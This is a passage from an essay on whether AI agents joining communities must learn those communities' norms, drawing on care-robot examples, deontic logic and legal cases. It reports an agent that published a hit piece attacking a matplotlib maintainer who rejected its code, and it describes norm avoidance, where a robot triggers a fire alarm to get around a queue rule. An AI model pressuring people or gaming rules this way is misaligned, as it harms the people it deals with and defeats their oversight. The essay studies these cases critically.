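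The advisers can explain a judgement by pointing to the arguments behind it, which an agent trained on penalties alone cannot do. But they need the norms in an explicit, structured form, and users often have to write them by hand. Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons why a norm does or does not apply in a given context. In the care home, it might help the advisers work out that the rule about the queue lapses in an emergency, though somebody would still have to supply the rule.

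Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms instead of respecting them. Suppose the robot may cross the queue only while the fire alarm is ringing. A robot that learns by trial and error might discover that it can reach the trolley sooner by setting off the alarm. This would break no rule about queues, and the robot would need to know the norm's exceptions very well to do it. Knowing the norms better will therefore not make an agent behave acceptably if it is looking for ways around them.

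### Agents in human communities

In February 2026, an AI agent encountered the norms of matplotlib, a volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent offered code for a small speed improvement in response to a request labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the offer, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

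Shambaugh, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), explains that the project's policy requires any new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the changes. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* adds that this particular request was open only to human contributors. The agent could write the code but lacked the standing to submit it alone, much like the care robot that ordered gloves without being a registered buyer. The label may have added to the confusion, since it seems to invite newcomers.

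*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a later post on Shambaugh's blog, reproduces a statement by the agent's anonymous operator and what the operator says were the agent's instructions. These told the agent to read the documentation and check the context before asking for help, and not to stand down when it was right. The operator reports supervising the agent very little and usually telling it to answer comments without asking.

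If the statement is true, the agent had a general instruction to look things up and still made an offer that the project did not accept. The only independent record of what it did is its activity on GitHub, which hosts the project, so outsiders cannot tell whether it never looked for the policy, misread it or ignored it. The agent also may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human pretended to be an AI.

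The agent later published an apology, but its operator had by then told it to act more professionally, so the apology does not necessarily show that the agent had learned from the maintainers' reaction.

A case like this can show that an agent may break a project's written norm despite an instruction to read the documentation, but not how often this happens. Agents that read a policy and stay away leave nothing to report, so the cases that attract attention are a poor sample. Projects that receive many contributions from agents could provide better evidence by counting how many agents break a stated rule and how many of those do so again after a maintainer points it out.

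According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an agent for four weeks in June 2026. The agents suggested people for their owners to meet and talked to one another on a forum that residents had set up for them. They wrote 469 posts and drafted a charter of rules for themselves. Disputes arose when one account played several characters and when somebody tried to make money from the discussions.

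These agents were founders rather than newcomers, since their group had no established norms for them to discover. The charter shows that agents can propose norms in words. An agent that arrived in the fourth week would have been a better test of whether agents learn the norms of a group they join, particularly if nobody had told it about the charter.

Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes an online world for AI agents in which each newcomer meets traditions, rivalries and texts that earlier agents left behind. On one newcomer's first day, an established agent stole 20 units of its energy and boasted about it. The newcomer did not retaliate but wrote a report about the theft, which other agents then discussed. Cognizant runs this world and chose the stories, and it gives no figures on whether newcomers learn the traditions. It could measure this by comparing how often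 agents go against a tradition on their first day and a week later.

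## Whether finding out is a duty and ignorance an excuse

The AI agent that offered code to matplotlib broke a written policy, and outsiders cannot tell whether it looked for one. If it did not, some people might excuse the breach because the agent did not know the rule, while others might object that it should have found out. That objection assumes a duty to inquire, which can mean quite different things.

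### Three senses of duty

A duty can be a task that a designer gives to an agent. Alrawagfeh uses the word this way when he makes the newcomer responsible for detecting norms. If a care home sent every robot an up-to-date list of its norms, the designer could drop the task.

An agent can also have a prudential duty to find out the norms, when it would lose more by not knowing them than by finding them out. The calculation of what an answer is worth to the care robot supports this kind of duty if it counts only the robot's own gains and losses. The duty lapses if nobody enforces the norm or the agent has nothing to lose. A rented robot that leaves the home tomorrow has little prudential reason to learn how the residents queue.

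Finally, a newcomer can owe it to a society's members to learn their norms. The residents who lose their places to the rented robot have the same complaint whether or not it comes back. Better methods of identifying norms make this obligation easier to meet, and sanctions give agents a motive to meet it, but only a moral or legal argument can show that it exists.

### The case for an obligation

One argument for a duty to find out rests on the newcomer's choice to enter. A queue works only because most people in it wait their turn. A newcomer that uses the snack trolley benefits from their patience, and it seems unfair to take that benefit without trying to learn what the others expect in return. The newcomer also brings a new risk. It should therefore take reasonable care to learn the rules, though it need not be certain of every one.

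This argument is weaker when the newcomer did not choose to enter. The manager decided that the care robot would work in the home, and the home gains from its work, so the argument applies more naturally to the manager than to the robot.

Courts commonly hold that ignorance of the law is no excuse. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this rule by arguing that excusing ignorance would encourage it, when lawmakers want people to know the law and obey it.

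The care robot's choice between a safe plan and a better one that might be forbidden shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose the staff waive the sanction for any robot that did not know the rule. The better plan is then worth its full 20 points to an ignorant robot. If the robot learns whether the plan is forbidden, it loses the excuse and can expect only 15.2 points, as in the original example. A self-interested robot would give up to 4.8 points to avoid being told.

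This is a reason not to excuse all ignorance, but it does not justify punishing a newcomer that took reasonable care and still got the rule wrong, since excusing that newcomer does not reward anyone for choosing not to learn the rules. The legal rule is stricter, partly because a court often cannot tell who made an honest effort. That justification is weaker for software if its logs record which notices it opened and what it asked.

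### Blame for not knowing

Philosophers have debated whether people are to blame for what they do in ignorance when the ignorance is their own fault. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), Holly Smith considers a doctor who fails to read a medical journal and so does not learn that a treatment can damage premature babies' eyes. The doctor later gives the treatment in good faith. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a "benighting act" and asks whether the doctor is to blame only for that or also for the resulting injury.

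The answer matters when two agents act alike but luck gives their acts different consequences. Suppose two robots ignore the notice at the entrance to the care home, and only one comes across a queue and disturbs the residents. The two are equally at fault if blame attaches only to the benighting act of ignoring the notice, but the robot that disturbed the residents is more at fault if blame extends to the consequences. Either way, the home should correct both robots, because the other one may come across a queue tomorrow.

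Gideon Rosen argued in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003) that such blame is harder to justify than it looks. He accepts that people have obligations to inform themselves. But he thinks someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which means for some earlier failure. If they did not realise that the earlier failure was wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too, and so on. They are therefore blameless unless they knowingly did wrong somewhere earlier in this chain, and they may never have done so.

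An obvious reply is that people blame one another for plain carelessness. A driver who pulls out without checking the mirror may never have decided to take a risk. If carelessness can be blameworthy in itself, there is no need to look further for a knowing wrong, and the law of negligence does not require one either.

If a robot's program has no step for checking house rules, the search for someone to blame leads back to the people who made it. If a developer considered adding the step but left it out to save time, knowing that residents might suffer, Rosen could accept that the developer was to blame. If the step never occurred to anyone, he would probably excuse them all, though a critic could still call them careless. Whether Rosen or the critic is right, the home has good reason to have the robot corrected.

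### Rules without notice

The opposing argument starts from the society's failure to make its rules known. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is deciding cases by a code he keeps secret. For Fuller, a ruler who does not make the rules available to those who must follow them has not made law at all.

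Fuller did not expect everybody to read the law. He pointed out that publication also lets people criticise a bad law, and that people often follow the example of others who know the law better. A newcomer that copies well-informed members may therefore benefit from published rules it has never read. Copying does not work for rules that apply only to newcomers, because there is nobody to copy.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lambert v. California* (1957) concerns a rule that people had no effective notice of. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone convicted of a serious crime to register with the chief of police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Each day without registering was a separate offence. Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for over seven years without registering. Police found this out when they arrested her on suspicion of another offence. The trial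 court did not let her prove that she had never heard of the requirement. It fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that ignorance of the law does not normally excuse, and that legislatures may punish people who did not know they were doing wrong. But Lambert had only remained in the city, and nothing in her circumstances would have prompted her to ask whether she had to register. She also had no chance to comply once she learned of the duty. The court held that a conviction required proof that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty and then failed to comply. It said that convicting her without such proof would be as bad as enforcing a law printed too small to read or written in a foreign language.

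Four of the nine judges dissented. Felix Frankfurter, writing for three of them, replied that many American laws had been used to convict people who had no idea they were breaking them. He saw no difference in fairness between convicting Lambert and imprisoning someone for five years for innocently breaking the narcotics laws. He also objected to drawing a constitutional line between acting and failing to act, and predicted that the decision would remain an isolated exception.

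*Lambert* is often cited against a duty to find out, but its reasoning also suggests when such a duty exists. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished her case from those involving an act, or a failure to act in circumstances that should alert a person to the consequences. The care robot acts when it crosses the common room, and a row of people facing a snack trolley might well prompt it to ask. But suppose the home requires visiting robots to register at the office within an hour, and has no sign or receptionist to tell them so. A robot that goes about its work without registering is in much the same position as Lambert.

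The case concerns the U.S. Constitution's limits on criminal punishment. Those limits don't apply to informal disapproval, so a nurse can still frown at a robot that had no way of knowing the rule, and the robot may first learn of the rule from that frown.

### Whether a duty to inquire follows from what an agent knows

Logicians have tried to state exactly how obligations depend on knowledge. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe a doctor, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma does not know this, so she has no obligation to treat him. When Sam's daughter Ann tells her, Uma acquires one. Ann therefore had an obligation to tell Uma.

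The logic assigns a value to each way that events might go:

| | Sam is ill | Sam is well |
|---|---|---|
| Uma treats him | 1 | 1 |
| Uma does not treat him | 0 | 2 |

An action is "good" if every best continuation of events includes it. Agent i is obliged to perform action a if only i can perform it and i knows that it is good, which Pacuit and colleagues write as K<sub>i</sub>G(a). Treating Sam is good if he is ill and not good if he is well. Until Ann speaks, Uma cannot rule out that he is well, so she does not know that treating him is good.

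This supports the view that the society must make its norms known. In another of the paper's examples, a nurse knows that a patient is allergic to the drug a doctor is about to inject, and she must tell the doctor. A nurse who sees the robot heading for the queue and knows that it has never heard of the rule is in a similar position.

However, an obligation to tell can disappear when many people could do it. Pacuit and colleagues compare a man who is alone on a beach when he sees a boy drowning with a man who is one of fifty people there. Only the man who is alone can assume that it is up to him to help. If twenty residents watch the robot approach the queue, each may leave it to someone else to speak up. The home could avoid this by making one member of staff responsible for new robots.

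The logic does not easily imply a duty to inquire. Suppose that Uma can call on Sam to ask how he is, which loses 0.1 points, and that she can offer treatment whether or not she has asked. If Sam is ill, the best course is to treat him without asking, which scores 1 point, while asking first would score 0.9. If he is well, the best course is to leave him alone without asking, which scores 2 points, while asking would score 1.9. Neither of the best courses includes asking, so asking is never good and never obligatory. If asking lost no points, some of the best courses would include it and others would not, so it would be permitted but still not obligatory.

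The logic picks out the best course for each way things might be, as if the agent already knew how things were. This is a problem because asking is useful only to an agent that does not know. The calculation of a question's value starts from what the agent believes, so it can recommend asking.

Pacuit and colleagues also define a weaker, default obligation, which depends on what the agent justifiably believes rather than on what it knows. If Uma hears groans through the wall and illness is the most plausible explanation, she has a default obligation to check on Sam, provided she can treat him only after seeing him. A 10 per cent chance of a stroke would not create this obligation if a harmless explanation was more plausible, because the logic ranks possibilities only by how plausible they are, not by how bad they would be.

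The paper includes a case where ignorance is no excuse. When a hospital patient called Mary has a heart attack, the hospital cannot plead that it did not know, because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times. Pacuit and colleagues leave this case outside their formal treatment. A user of their logic could add the duty by giving a low value to every course of events in which the hospital fails to monitor its patients. The logic would then imply an obligation to monitor, but only because the user had assumed that monitoring mattered. The user would assume this because the hospital has taken Mary in, which resembles the argument from entry.

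The duty to find out a norm is safer to express as an action, such as checking a camera or reading a notice, than as a duty to know the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* describes a puzzle about duties to know that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. A bank is being robbed, and the guard ought to know that it is. Nobody can know something false, so "the guard knows the bank is being robbed" implies that the bank is being robbed. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something that ought to be the case also ought to be the case, so the bank ought to be robbed. By the same steps, if a robot ought to know that crossing is prohibited, then crossing ought to be prohibited, even if the rule is a bad one.

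*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later system that shows how an announcement creates an obligation. When Ann shouts in the street that her father is ill, the announcement removes every possibility in which he is well. Uma treats him in the best of the remaining possibilities, so she is now obliged to treat him. In another scenario, two people have to bet correctly on a coin under a cup. Neither is obliged to bet on heads until one of them looks and sees that the coin shows heads, and then only she is.

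A newcomer may have an obligation to behave properly before it has any specific obligation it could name. This does not by itself imply a duty to inquire into the society's norms, just as an obligation to bet correctly on what is under a cup does not by itself imply an obligation to look.

The agents in both logics know the norms but lack some of the facts. Uma, for example, knows that doctors should treat the sick but does not know that Sam is ill. A modeller could treat "the home has a rule against crossing" as one more unknown fact. The care robot would then have no obligation to obey the rule until it learned of it, however little it had done to find out. This would excuse all ignorance and bring back the incentive not to look.

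### Who bears the duty when the newcomer is software

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents. They focus mainly on future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, and on high-stakes uses such as government. Such an agent would be a "legal actor", meaning that the law could attribute actions to it and judge them against its duties, without giving it the rights of a person. To the objection that AI systems are only tools, they reply that if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

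Many legal duties depend on what a person knew, so the proposal needs a way to decide what an AI agent knows. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting an agent as knowing whatever information it received while running, and perhaps whatever appeared often in its training data. A coding agent with the project's AGENTS.md file in its context would then count as knowing the project's rules. But a crawler that never opened robots.txt would not count as knowing that file's rules, so a developer could protect the crawler by making sure it never opened the file. To prevent this, a court would also have to consider what the agent could have learned with reasonable care.

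Imposing duties on an agent need not relieve the people behind it of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues set out possible duties for those who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. A developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, while a company that deploys a lawless agent might be liable no matter how careful the company had been. They also quote a principle from Ayres and Balkin that people should not generally be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Under this principle, if a temporary care worker would have to read the house rules before starting a shift, an agency could not avoid that requirement by sending a robot.

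These duties concern law, but a similar division could work for a society's own norms. The developer cannot know the norms of every care home, but can build a robot that looks for house rules and asks about them. The deployer knows where the robot is going and can give it the rules or tell it whom to ask. The host, whoever runs the society the robot enters, knows the norms best and can give notice of them. In the care home, the manager is both deployer and host. In matplotlib's case, the hosts were the volunteers who ran the project, and the deployer was an operator they had never met. The volunteers could publish a policy but could not make the operator read it.

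The robot can do its part only if others have made that possible. If it could ask a nurse, recognised the risk and had time, it makes sense to say that it should have asked. If its developer gave it no means of asking, the complaint is against the developer or whoever chose that robot for the job.

Giving an agent a duty also doesn't ensure that it will comply. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that agents will not follow the law by default, and that violations will be harder to detect as agents become more capable of deception. They would therefore require some AI agents used by government to pass a test of law-following before deployment, instead of relying on liability afterwards. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the law already has analogues of the actor they propose, which has duties but no personhood, and what technical constraints there are on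 aligning an agent with the law. Even if the law can give a robot duties, imposing them is useful only if the robot can carry them out.

Another objection, from the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, is that an AI that follows human preferences will obey a law anyway if the law is obviously good in all circumstances. One reply there is that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that simply pursue their own objectives. The objection is also weaker for a newcomer, which may not know the local preferences. The robot can't act on the residents' preference that it stay out of the queue until it learns that there is a queue.

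Specialists have not settled these questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) report discussions among more than forty scholars and are not meant to present a consensus.

### Knowing a norm and obeying it

A newcomer that has found out a norm still has to decide what to do about it. In a model by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, an agent decides separately whether to join a society, whether to adopt its norms and whether to comply with them. It joins if

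importance of the goals the society would help ≥ importance of the goals its norms would hinder.

The agent has to know which norms would apply to it before it can make this comparison. A newcomer that knows only some of them may join a society it would have avoided had it known the rest. It therefore has a prudential reason to find out the main norms before entering, while it is still free to stay away.

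An agent may find it harder to leave a society than to join it. In an example from López y López and colleagues, an agent that borrows from a credit bureau has to stay until it has repaid the money. Their agent may also stay in a society whose norms hinder its goals more than membership helps them, because it has made commitments, wants to return a favour, belongs to a group whose members help one another, or faces a threat from another member. A care robot that has promised a resident a glass of water should bring it before leaving the home.

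Agents in this model adopt a norm only if a recognised authority issued it. This condition suits a marketplace better than a snack queue, whose rules the residents may have worked out among themselves. An agent that adopts a norm may still disobey it. If the norm conflicts with its goals, the agent weighs those goals against the ones that punishment would hinder, and may choose to violate the norm and accept the punishment. López y López and colleagues assume for simplicity that punishment always follows a violation. Where violations often go unpunished, such an agent would behave worse after learning how weak the enforcement was.

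They give three reasons for modelling deliberate violations: an agent's goals can conflict with the norms, the norms can conflict with one another, and the agent can belong to more than one society. The care robot is subject to the customs of the home, its manufacturer's instructions and the law of the country. Suppose the night staff have a custom of not recording residents' falls, although the law requires a record. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, so a robot built to their design would refuse to follow the custom.

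The robot can't sensibly refuse to follow the custom unless it knows about it. If it notices only that the night records contain no falls, it may conclude that nobody fell. An agent can therefore have a duty to find out a society's norms without having to obey them, and that duty may be most valuable where the norms are harmful.

Outside law will not settle every conflict. For example, the residents may have a legal habit of refusing a seat to somebody they dislike. The robot could decline to help enforce it, or could tell the manager. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that the law should be the only constraint on AI agents, or that agents should do no moral reasoning. They also expect that even law-following agents will occasionally need to break the law.

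### How much inquiry is reasonable

American courts have a rough formula for reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. Under it, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If a question would reliably settle whether an action is prohibited, the newcomer should ask when the burden of asking is less than the expected harm to others that the answer could prevent. In these constructed cases, the burden of asking is 1 point, which includes the time of the person who answers.

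| Action | Chance of prohibition | Harm if prohibited | Expected harm | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an empty room | 1% | 5 | 0.05 | No |
| Crossing in front of a row of seated residents | 30% | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Giving a resident pills left on a table | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |

Asking about the pills matters far more than asking about the seated residents, even though a prohibition is much less likely in the case of the pills. An agent that asks only when it thinks it is probably about to break a rule will therefore miss some of the most important cases.

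How easily an agent can learn the rules depends on how they are made known. If the robot loses only 0.01 points by reading a sign at the door of the home, it should read the sign even before crossing an empty room. If the only copy of the rules is in a locked office, asking a member of staff may be the most that anyone can expect. Questions also take up other people's time. A nurse can easily answer one question from one robot, but hundreds of coding agents asking questions could overwhelm a volunteer project, so an agent should read the published policy first and ask only about what it leaves open.

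If nobody answers, the robot should leave the pills alone and look for a nurse, because a mistake could be severe and hard to reverse. It can go ahead with a minor action if nothing suggests that the action is prohibited, and watch how people react. If somebody objects, the robot has the notice that Lambert never received in time, and it can no longer plead ignorance of that rule.

Software complicates the idea of a first offence, because an operator with robots in a hundred homes can pass one robot's correction on to all of them overnight. If the robots share a habit of ignoring signs and one has been corrected for it, the operator can hardly plead ignorance when a different robot ignores a sign in a second home. A correction about how one home queues for snacks may not apply in the next, where residents may queue differently or not at all, so the robot there will have to ask again.
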